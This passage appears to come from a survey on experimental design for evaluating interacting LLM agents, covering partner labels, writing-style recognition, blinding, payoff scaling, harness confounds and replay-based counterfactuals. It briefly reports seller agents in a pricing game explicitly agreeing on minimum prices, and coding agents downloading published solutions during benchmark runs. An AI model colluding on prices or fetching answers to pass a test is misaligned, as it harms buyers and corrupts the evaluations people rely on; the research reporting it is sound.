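A label can affect the partner too, by changing how the agent treats it. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model write guidance to help another solve math problems. The writer's prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent". Weaker solvers got up to 10% more problems right when the prompt named them, while strong solvers hardly benefited. Only the writer's prompt changed, so the improvement must have come through the guidance.

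### Telling agents how similar they are

Telling a model "You are playing yourself" may affect its choice because it implies that the partner will choose the same way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten decisions at each score.

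| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, reaching 100% at a similarity between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% throughout |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

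An agent can have a selfish reason to cooperate with a similar partner. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that thinks its partner will switch along with it with probability *b* expects 2*b* points from cooperating, so it expects to gain by switching if *b* is above one half. This argument is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's. The models' written reasoning mostly followed this argument and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity.

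The reasoning makes sense only if the score is evidence of how the partner will play. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the scores came from various tests, including random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as less informative, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

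With real similarity scores, the same set of models could end up almost entirely defecting or mostly cooperating. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often the models gave the same answers on a very hard exam, the models captured about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models judged their similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they captured 62%. The same models played in both cases, so the difference came from the label.

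### Crossing the true partner with the stated one

Evaluators often compare self-play with cross-play while telling the agents the truth about their partners. The label then changes whenever the partner does. The remedy is to cross the two factors, which means lying in half the cells. Here are invented cooperation rates, in percent:

| Actual partner | Told "a copy of you" | Told "a different model" |
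|---|---|---|
| A copy | 80 | 60 |
| A different model | 50 | 45 |

With honest labels, the evaluator would see only the 80 and the 45, a gap of 35 points. With the full table, the evaluator can split this gap between the actual partner and the label. Changing the partner but not the label makes a difference of 30 or 15 points, or 22.5 on average. Changing the label but not the partner makes a difference of 20 or 5 points, or 12.5 on average.

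The interaction effect is 15 points because the "copy" label raises cooperation more when it is true. One explanation is that the agent recognizes that the label is false when its partner doesn't write or play like a copy. Another is that both agents received the same label, and copies respond more strongly to each other's extra cooperation. The evaluator can exclude the second explanation by changing one agent's label and keeping its partner's prompt fixed.

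Long and Teplica ran experiments close to both rows. Their first two used partners that were different models, and a third put four real copies of a model in one group. In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt contributed up to 2.5 points *more* when told, correctly, that its partners were copies, whereas it had contributed less when the label was false. The comparison can't establish that the truth of the label made the difference, because the groups also grew from two players to four.

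The two-by-two design separates the label from the real partner, but the "actual partner" factor still combines conduct with style. In games where agents exchange only moves, an agent can't recognize its partner's writing, although an unusual pattern of play could still reveal which model the partner is. Where agents exchange messages, the evaluator has to account for style separately.

### Can agents recognize each other's writing?

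Choi and colleagues also asked models to name the family of the model that wrote a text, such as a summary, a math solution or an answer about politics. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a family's texts that a model correctly identifies with how often it is right when it names that family. Models scored highest on their own family. On summaries, for example, GPT models scored 0.36 for GPT texts and 0.03 for Claude texts.

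A model that habitually guesses its own family could get nearly the same result without any self-recognition. Two of the nine models that wrote the texts were GPT models. An identifier that always answered "GPT" would find all of their texts and be right two times in nine, for an F1 of 0.36 if the score covers all nine models.

There is better evidence that models sometimes recognize *other* families. Claude models scored 0.28 for GPT's summaries, perhaps because GPT's writing is common in training data. With six answers to choose from, identifiers were right 34% of the time about models released before the identifier's training data ended and 15% of the time about newer ones. A partner released last month may therefore be fairly hard to identify, at least until agents can read about it online.

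A newer model did much better in another test. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave four models identical instructions for analyzing political statements, then removed the models' names from the analyses. Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified which model had written an analysis 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 40 labeled examples, it was right 99.6% of the time. The older Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing without examples. A small classifier trained for the task scored an F1 of 0.978 on new statements. Some clues were obvious. GPT-5.2 kept writing "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini models may mention that Google trained them.

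Dietrich suggests that Claude's lead over Llama may come from recognizing its own work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts but only 79% of its own.

These tests show that a text contains evidence of which model wrote it, and that some models can identify the writer when asked. An agent in the middle of a negotiation may never consider which model its partner is. After a match, an evaluator can give the transcript to a fresh copy of the agent and ask which model the partner was. If the copy does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have affected the match. If it does better, the live agent may or may not have used the information.

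### Hiding names and hiding style

*Blinding* an agent means keeping it from knowing which partner it has. Removing names is the easy part, but names can reach an agent by several routes. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which three AI advocates score political statements on scales from −2 to +2, see each other's scores and reasoning, and may then revise their own. The advocates also receive notes from an AI fact-checker. Model names appeared both in these notes and in what the advocates saw of each other.

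Dietrich measured how far advocates moved toward the average of the other two, and compared runs with visible names to runs with hidden ones. Positive numbers in the first two columns mean that visible names made advocates follow each other more. The third column shows how much the results changed when Dietrich ran the visible-name condition a second time:

| Advocates | Effect of names among advocates | Effect of all names | Change between identical runs |
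|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
| Three Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
| Three GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

Dietrich concludes that hiding names in only one place is misleading, because the effects of the two routes cancel out, and that visible names increase conformity among copies but reduce it in mixed groups. The evidence for this is weak, since none of the effects was statistically significant, and for the Gemini and mixed groups the effect was smaller than the difference between identical runs. The largest effect was in the GPT group, and almost all of it came from naming the fact-checker. The fact-checker was a Gemini model, so shared identity can't explain this. Removing names everywhere is still good practice, because it takes little effort and a name left in one place can undo the effect of removing the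 others.

Style is harder to remove. Dietrich argues that removing it completely would require paraphrasing the messages, with a separate model rewriting each one before the agent reads it. The evaluator can then test the blinding by using a classifier to try to identify the original writers. The blinding has worked if the classifier does no better than chance.

Paraphrasing adds the paraphraser's own style, so if Claude rewrites every message and the agent under test is also Claude, every partner may sound like a copy of that agent. Using a paraphraser from a model family outside the experiment avoids this. The evaluator should also paraphrase the messages in every condition, including self-play, so that rewriting doesn't vary along with the partner.

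The more serious problem is that rewriting can change conduct. A paraphraser may soften a threat, drop a condition from an offer or make a vague promise sound firm. If 2% of rewritten messages change in substance, about a third of 20-message negotiations will contain at least one such change. Sending prices and acceptances through separate fields that the paraphraser can't change protects the most important content, but not arguments or tone. Replacing free text with a menu of standard messages removes nearly all style, but also removes persuasion, so a model that wins by arguing well would lose its advantage.

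If paraphrasing changes the results, the agent may have been responding to the partner's style, or the new wording may have lost something that mattered. A crossed design can help distinguish these explanations. One model decides on each move and states it in plain terms, and another turns that into a message. With two models in each role, there are four combinations. Changing only the writer estimates the effect of style, and changing only the decision-maker estimates the effect of conduct. Style and conduct are easiest to separate when the moves are things like prices or votes. In a debate, the choice of words is a large part of what a partner does, so no design can change style or conduct while holding the other fixed.

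## Separating the environment from the agents in it

Economists who compare bargainers from different countries have much the same problem as evaluators who compare models. Each group has its own language, currency and local experimenter, any of which could make the group look generous or tough. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, dealt with this by running two games in every city.

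In the bargaining game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In the market game, nine buyers make offers to one seller for an item that is worth the same to each of them, so competition should push the price up until the seller gets nearly all of that value. Players in all four cities divided 1,000 tokens, which kept the numbers the same across currencies. In Pittsburgh, the 1,000 tokens were worth $10 in some sessions and $30 in others, to test whether purchasing power mattered.

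The markets converged on the predicted price in every city. In the bargaining game, theory predicts that the proposer keeps almost everything, but this did not happen in any city, and offers differed between cities. By the end, the most common offer was half of the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana and about 40% in Jerusalem, with Tokyo in between. Each city's market had the same language, currency and experimenter as its bargaining sessions. A clumsy translation or an intimidating experimenter would probably have disturbed the market too, so Roth and colleagues tentatively attributed the differences in bargaining to culture. The lower offers in Jerusalem did not lead to more rejections, which suggests that people on both sides had a different idea of a reasonable offer, not simply that the proposers were greedier.

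The market is a useful control only if a bad translation could have changed its results. With nine buyers, two determined bidders are enough to drive up the price, so a translation that made everyone a little more generous might have changed the bargaining without changing the market price.

Each model also comes with its developer's interface, its own format for calling tools, a limit on output length and perhaps a filter that blocks some replies. An evaluator can copy the four-city design by adding a control task that uses the same interface and has an obvious right answer, such as accepting the better of two posted prices. If a model fails this task, its strange bargaining may have little to do with its character.

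Other parts of the environment can mislead an evaluator in similar ways:

| Part of the environment | What it can look like | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Selfishness or generosity | The same game with payoffs that change which choice pays best, and with payoffs that don't |
| Information | Carelessness or conformity | The same facts, given to one agent or spread among several |
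| Communication channels | Collusion or secrecy | The same agents and task, with the channel open or closed |
| Group size | Laziness | The same task and total budget, with more or fewer agents |
| Turn order | Rudeness or dominance | The same agents in a different order, or with a rule that they read their messages before acting |
| Tools | Skill or dishonesty | The same task with and without the tool |
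| Harness | Incompetence or stubbornness | The same model in two harnesses, next to a rerun in one of them |

### What stands in for payment

To see how people respond to a market's rules, an experimenter needs to know what those people want. The economist Vernon Smith set out the standard solution, *induced value*, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter might promise to pay a buyer $5, minus the purchase price, for buying an otherwise worthless token. As long as people prefer more money to less, the buyer will act as though the token were worth $5. The experimenter has therefore chosen the buyer's goal and can change it by changing the $5 figure.

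Evaluators can't pay a language model, so they give it an instruction such as "maximize your points". The model may follow this instruction, but it may also respond to the story, the persona or the look of the numbers. Varying the payoffs can show whether its choices depend on the points.

One test is to multiply every payoff by the same number. An agent that cares only about points has no reason to change its behavior when this happens. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Five models each played copies of themselves in five languages, with cooperative or selfish personas, at ten scales ranging from a hundredth of the original penalties to a thousand times as much. Across the 10,000 games, cooperation shifted substantially with scale, often in opposite directions for different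 models. At the smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when given the selfish persona than when given the cooperative one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the opposite pattern at larger scales, so testing only one scale could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a persona increases or decreases cooperation.

A change of this kind doesn't prove that a model is confused. Suppose an agent dislikes betraying its partner as much as it dislikes three extra units of penalty. In the original game, defecting saves it 2 or 4 units in a round, depending on what the partner does. At a tenth of that scale it saves at most 0.4, so the agent cooperates. At ten times the scale it saves at least 20, so the agent defects. This agent is consistent, but its goal differs from the one in its instructions. People's cooperation also varies somewhat with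 the stakes.

A model that ignored the payoffs would pass the scaling test, so the evaluator also needs to change which choice has the highest payoff and check that the model's behavior changes too. A model that chooses based on its points will respond to this change but not to the scaling.

The languages in this experiment also show how easily a goal can go wrong in translation. The game states its payoffs as penalties:

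| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 10 | 2 |

An agent that wants to minimize its penalty should choose A whatever its partner does, so A is defection and B is cooperation. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts tell agents to maximize a reward. A perfectly selfish agent that took this literally would prefer 10 to 6 and 2 to 0, so it would always choose B and be recorded as cooperating every time. Han and colleagues kept the flaw so that their prompts would match an earlier study's, and they treat the five languages as five different stimuli rather than as translations of one. Because the instructions differ, a higher cooperation rate in Arabic than in French can't show that a model is more cooperative in Arabic.

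### The same models under different rules

*CoopEval* measures how much rules can change when the models and their stated goal stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. They then added one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
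- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see those partners' past moves. In a fuller version, they also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a public plan that depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. The table shows each model's average payoff against all the others, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

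| Rules | Average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
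| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

An evaluator who ran only the top row would conclude that the five newer models are selfish, while one who ran only mediation would find that most of them cooperate well. The rules affect scores more here than the choice among those five models does. Without a mechanism, the five models' scores span 0.06 points, while contracts raise the average for all six models by 0.73 points.

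The effect of the rules also depends on the model. Mediation raises Claude's score by 0.75 and GPT-4o's by 0.38. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

These scores are payoffs, so a low one does not mean that a model defected. GPT-4o scores below zero without a mechanism because it still cooperates about half the time in most of the games while its partners take advantage. Claude's 0.56 with contracts may have a similar cause, since Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice under those rules. That estimate also varies a lot (±0.29). Scores can exceed 1 because contracts move points from one player to another.

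Comparing the two kinds of reputation comes closest to isolating one part of the environment, because they differ only in how much history the players see. Players cooperated slightly less when they saw more history, though the difference is within the margin of error. The other mechanisms change more than incentives. Contracts, for instance, add a round of proposals and a vote, and discussing cooperation could encourage it even if the contract awarded no points. Running the same procedure with a zero-point contract would test this.

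Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if they all hunt the stag, and no one gains by deserting. Selfish and cooperative players both have reason to hunt the stag, so the game works as a control task, like the market in the four cities. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better outcome, so some of their poor results in the other games may come from playing badly rather than from selfishness.

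### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues kept the model, the users' requests and the resources the same, and varied how agents represented the users. A *coordinator* is a single agent that serves every user. In a *team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. A *silent team* is the same as a team, except that the agents can't message each other.

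In one environment, researchers' agents share a budget of tokens (the units of text that models process) that is too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents compete to get code merged before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which means moving somebody else's routine appointment. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

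| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code merging | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, agents arrange a shared food order or trip. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

A coordinator differs from a team in more than the number of agents. It also knows every request, works for everyone and has nobody to persuade. Further comparisons help separate the effects of these differences.

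The value of a message channel depends on what else the environment offers. Closing the channel cut the Opus 5 team's score on the token budget from 30% to 7%, but in the clinic it raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.5% to 81%. Agents there could still pass on what they knew through shared patient notes.

The clinic experiment also varied how information arrived. In half the scenarios, a patient gave all the facts about their case in one call. In the other half, the facts were scattered over two to five calls, and in a team those calls could involve different agents. These are the success rates, in percent:

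| Model | Together: coordinator | Together: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 11.3 |
| Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 | −1.2 |

The last column is the interaction effect between arrangement and information. GPT-5.6-sol's team does almost as well as its coordinator when the facts arrive together, so most of its shortfall comes from scattered information. Opus 5's team trails its coordinator by a similar amount either way. Its agents often had the facts they needed, but tended to book the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

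When Paliskara and colleagues gave the team's agents three instructions, including one to insist on same-day visits, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. This shows that a prompt can fix the behavior. The new rate is also higher than its coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator did not have those instructions, so the comparison does not show that teams beat coordinators at this task.

An experiment can change what a group knows without changing what its members read overall. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) did this with groups of nine agents that each requested resource A, requested resource B or waited. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent's prompt contained a random number, which was the same for all nine members of a group in one condition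 and different for each member in the other. Across the 24 groups, each prompt appeared equally often in both conditions.

One model requested A almost as often when the numbers differed within a group (158 out of 216) as when they did not (160). But choices varied more within each group, and nine groups completed all eight jobs. The agents were no more likely on average to choose B, but they had stopped all making the same choice at once. An observer might have mistaken this for the agents becoming less conformist.

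### Who acts before reading the message

In some of the teams' failures in the shared-order environment, one user asked for only a side dish, and another user's agent checked out without ordering it. The agent that seemed inconsiderate had often not seen the request. Someone had sent it in 94% to 99% of these episodes, but the harness had shown it to the agent in time in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had been shown the request honored it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not.

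Those figures are correlations, since episodes in which messages arrive late may differ in other ways. Paliskara and colleagues therefore reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed episodes and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded. When they reran the failures with no change, 46% and 30% succeeded, because some of the original failures were due to chance and unlikely to recur. Without that control, the rule would have looked about 2.6 times as effective as it was for Opus 5, and about 1.9 times for Sonnet 5.

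Besides the timing of turns, researchers can change which agent moves first. In the study of interaction topology, reordering agents with identical instructions changed the outcome dramatically.

### Bigger groups

In the token-budget environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. These drops show that inactivity is not a fixed trait of either model. But the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so the drops may not be due to team size alone. Running the same jobs with the users divided among either four or sixteen agents would isolate the effect of size.

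Adding a team lead helped at every team size. Teams of four and eight users that had a lead and an instruction to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. This suggests that nobody in the original teams had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game playable in a web browser, and varied group size together with model generation and prompt. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The basic prompt told agents to form teams. A second prompt specified the teams, such as programmers and play testers, and a third made one agent the CEO.

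All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were almost impossible to understand. Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference, but comparing games that are all bad can't show much about which prompt is better. A CEO might still help with an easier project, as the team lead did with the token budget.

The models differed more clearly in how their agents worked. Anthropic tracked the fraction of proposed code changes that each swarm merged into the shared program. This fraction fell as swarms grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs. Because the difference between models depended on swarm size, a test with ten agents would have understated the gap between generations. Anthropic doesn't say how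 many swarms it ran in each condition, which makes smaller differences hard to judge.

A high merge rate did not always mean good teamwork. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by keeping mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while also working on each other's code. Anthropic needed the second measure, how much code the agents shared, to distinguish cooperation from working separately.

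Anthropic also tested a private communication channel in its pricing game. With the channel open, three to eight competing sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With it closed, they made no explicit agreement but still matched prices on the public listings board. The board is also a communication channel, and showing its prices only after a delay would test how much the sellers relied on it.

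### When the harness looks like the model

Harnesses can cause large differences in scores. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a programming test with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. If one lab tests its model in the first harness and a rival tests its model in the second, any difference in scores could come from the models, the harnesses, or both.

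Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked how many of these differences would remain after a rerun. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of problems, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model.

Some pairings did show real harness effects. On a larger set of problems, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70% in the OpenCode harness and 78% to 79% in the other two. The lower score coincided with replies that hit the output limit, because OpenCode does not let the model continue a cut-off reply. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, solving 27 of the 45 hard problems in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. Testing both models only in OpenCode would underrate Qwen. Model choice still tends to matter more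 than harness choice. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of effects was about five times as large for models as for harnesses.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Liu and Han tested agents that worked alone, serving a retail customer always simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing only how the harness organized the agent's work moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points and could triple the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. But each combination had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two.

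Access to a tool can also be mistaken for skill. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the internet, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they downloaded the published solution. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

A token limit can make a method of collaboration look bad. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K, 2026) used AI judges to score software designs from 12 arrangements of agents. In three of these, an agent merged three independent designs into one. Two of the three came last, with about 3.7 points out of 5, while a single agent's first draft scored 4.5. The merging agent read about 25,000 tokens and wrote only around 5,000, and the paper attributes the poor results to this compression. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging with a scoring guide reached 4.3. Raising the merging agent's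 output limit would show how much of the problem the limit causes.

In a game between agents, a harness fault that affects one agent can also affect its partners. The clinic's harness permanently removed any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. GPT-5.6-terra's silent team lost agents this way in 118 of its 120 episodes. In the scattered scenarios, 75 calls to removed agents went unanswered, and at least 63 urgent patients who tried to call back missed their deadlines. The removal rule was part of the cause of these failures, which would look like neglect by the model in the outcome data alone.

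Refusals and filters raise the same difficulty. In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the software asked again if it could not interpret a reply and recorded a defection after three failures, so a model that refused to play a game about criminals would be recorded as betraying its partner. The researchers kept such cases to at most 2% of decisions, so they can't have changed the results much. An evaluator with a stricter filter or a more sensitive topic might see far more of them and should count failed replies separately from defections.

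## Tracing an effect through the course of an interaction

A comparison of whole runs can show that a factor matters without showing how it affects the outcome. In *Project Deal*, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller. Opus may have asked for more, held out longer or received higher offers from buyers, and anyone who wanted to protect buyers would need to know which.

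Comparing only the runs in which partners behaved alike can mislead, because the treatment itself affects how partners behave. Suppose half of all buyers have $70 to spend and half have $50, and each spends everything whether the seller is friendly or aggressive. All buyers stay polite to a friendly seller, but an aggressive seller angers only the buyers with $50. Among polite buyers, friendly sellers average $60 and aggressive sellers average $70, so aggression seems to raise revenue by $10 when it has no effect. Random assignment gave both kinds of seller the same mix of buyers, but keeping only the polite buyers removes the $50 buyers from the aggressive sellers' runs and not from the friendly sellers' runs. Controlling for politeness in a regression produces the same false $10.

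### Replaying from a saved turn

With software agents, an evaluator can give partners an identical past instead of searching for runs in which they happened to act alike:

1. Run the interaction and save its full state at a chosen turn, including what each agent has seen.
2. Make copies of that state. In some, change one thing, such as the model that runs one agent from then on, or the wording of one message. Leave the others unchanged as controls.
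3. Let every copy continue live, many times.
4. Compare the average outcome of the changed copies with that of the controls.

The result is the effect of the change at one turn of one run, so an evaluator who wants a more general answer has to repeat the procedure from many turns of many runs.

The controls are essential because a run copied without changes rarely repeats the original. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) saved the runs of two Qwen models on programming problems and switched models partway through. When the larger model took over early from the smaller one, the next action differed from the original in 74% of cases, but it also differed in 35% of the controls. In the other direction, the figures were 77% and 6%. All runs used temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

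Gonuguntla also tested a method that takes less compute, which skips the live continuation and pastes in what the new model did in an earlier run. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the states in the original log still occurred, so most of the pasted actions were responses to situations that no longer existed. Predictions based on the logs were wrong for all three switches that succeeded and for two that failed. These counts are small because the models hardly ever solved a problem.

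Those agents worked alone, but *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a replay design for agents that interact, in a hidden-role game like Werewolf. The researchers played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every game day. They then replayed each day with one player's speech reworded, doing this for every living player in turn. They ran each control twice to measure the noise, and reduced it by having the control and reworded versions share all model calls up to the first reworded speech.

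A replay can also stop after a single decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept an agent's history fixed and varied only the latest message. The agent saw its partner's real message, the same text presented as its own, a dummy text in the partner's format, or nothing. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of what a message says from the effect of who seems to have sent it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning to a user, a tool or a memory. Models corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from one of these other sources.

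It is easy to save an incomplete state without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream that determined when tools failed, and saving it removed every mismatch. Evaluators should therefore check restored copies against the original run, not only against each other. With several agents, the snapshot must also include each agent's private memory and any undelivered messages.

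### How much of a debate is the debate?

When AI agents debate a question, they tend to change their answers and converge. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much of this would happen without a debate. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each agent then answered again from the same starting point in three parallel versions:

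| What the agent saw | Changed its answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 37% | 42.2% |
| The others' answers | 47% | 44.5% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 51% | 45.9% |

Half of the answers changed in the full debate, and 37% changed with no other agents involved. Someone who ran only the full debate might attribute all of the changes to the other agents.

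Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when asked to reconsider, they changed 960 (29.3%) to another agent's answer when they saw what the others had said. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The 29.3% probably overstates the influence of other agents, because each version ran only once and an answer that stayed the same after one request to reconsider might change after a second. Seeing the others' answers was the only condition in which 1,094 answers changed, while 581 changed only when the agent did not see them. Chance alone would make these two numbers about equal. The excess shows that the other agents had a real effect, but chance could account for up to about half of the 1,094. Running the reconsideration version twice would show how many answers that stayed the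 same the first time change without the agent seeing the others' answers.

The debate did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time both after private reconsideration and after the full debate, which used 57% more tokens. This was a single round among copies of one model, and other models behave differently. On reconsideration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the control also matters. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

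### Total and direct effects

After a swap, the replay measures the *total effect* if partners can react to the change, and the *direct effect* if the evaluator keeps their replies the same as in the original run.

Suppose a coder and a reviewer write a program together, and it ends up with 10 bugs. The evaluator replaces the coder's model but keeps the reviewer's original comments, and the program has 7 bugs, so the direct effect is −3. When the reviewer is free to respond to the new code, the program has 9 bugs, so the total effect is −1. The new coder is better, but its tidy code makes the reviewer less careful. A team choosing between the two coders needs the total effect, while the direct effect shows what the team could gain by keeping the reviewer as careful as before.

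However, recorded replies soon stop making sense. The reviewer may comment on a line the new coder never wrote, or a recorded buyer may accept an offer the new seller never made. So direct effects are easiest to interpret over a turn or two, or when the moves are simple enough to script.

The same distinction applies to an agent's own past. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an evaluator deletes an error from the history an agent sees but leaves the files the error damaged, the replay measures only the direct effect of seeing the error. To measure the total effect, the evaluator has to go back to before the error.

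Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, ask how much of an action's effect passes through one particular agent. In their main example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. With treatment E, the patient would probably have recovered. Perhaps E is the better treatment, or perhaps recommending it would have led the clinician to step in. To find out, they compare three versions of events:

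- **The actual world.** The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it did.
- **The alternative world.** The AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician react naturally from then on.
- **The mixed world.** The AI recommends C and repeats all its actual later recommendations, but the clinician does what they would have done in the alternative world.

The effect through the clinician is the difference in outcome between the mixed world and the actual one.

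Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated this interaction using trained software as both the clinician and the AI. In failed treatments, they identified single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone. Blaming the AI's recommendation in those cases would overlook the clinician's part in the outcome.

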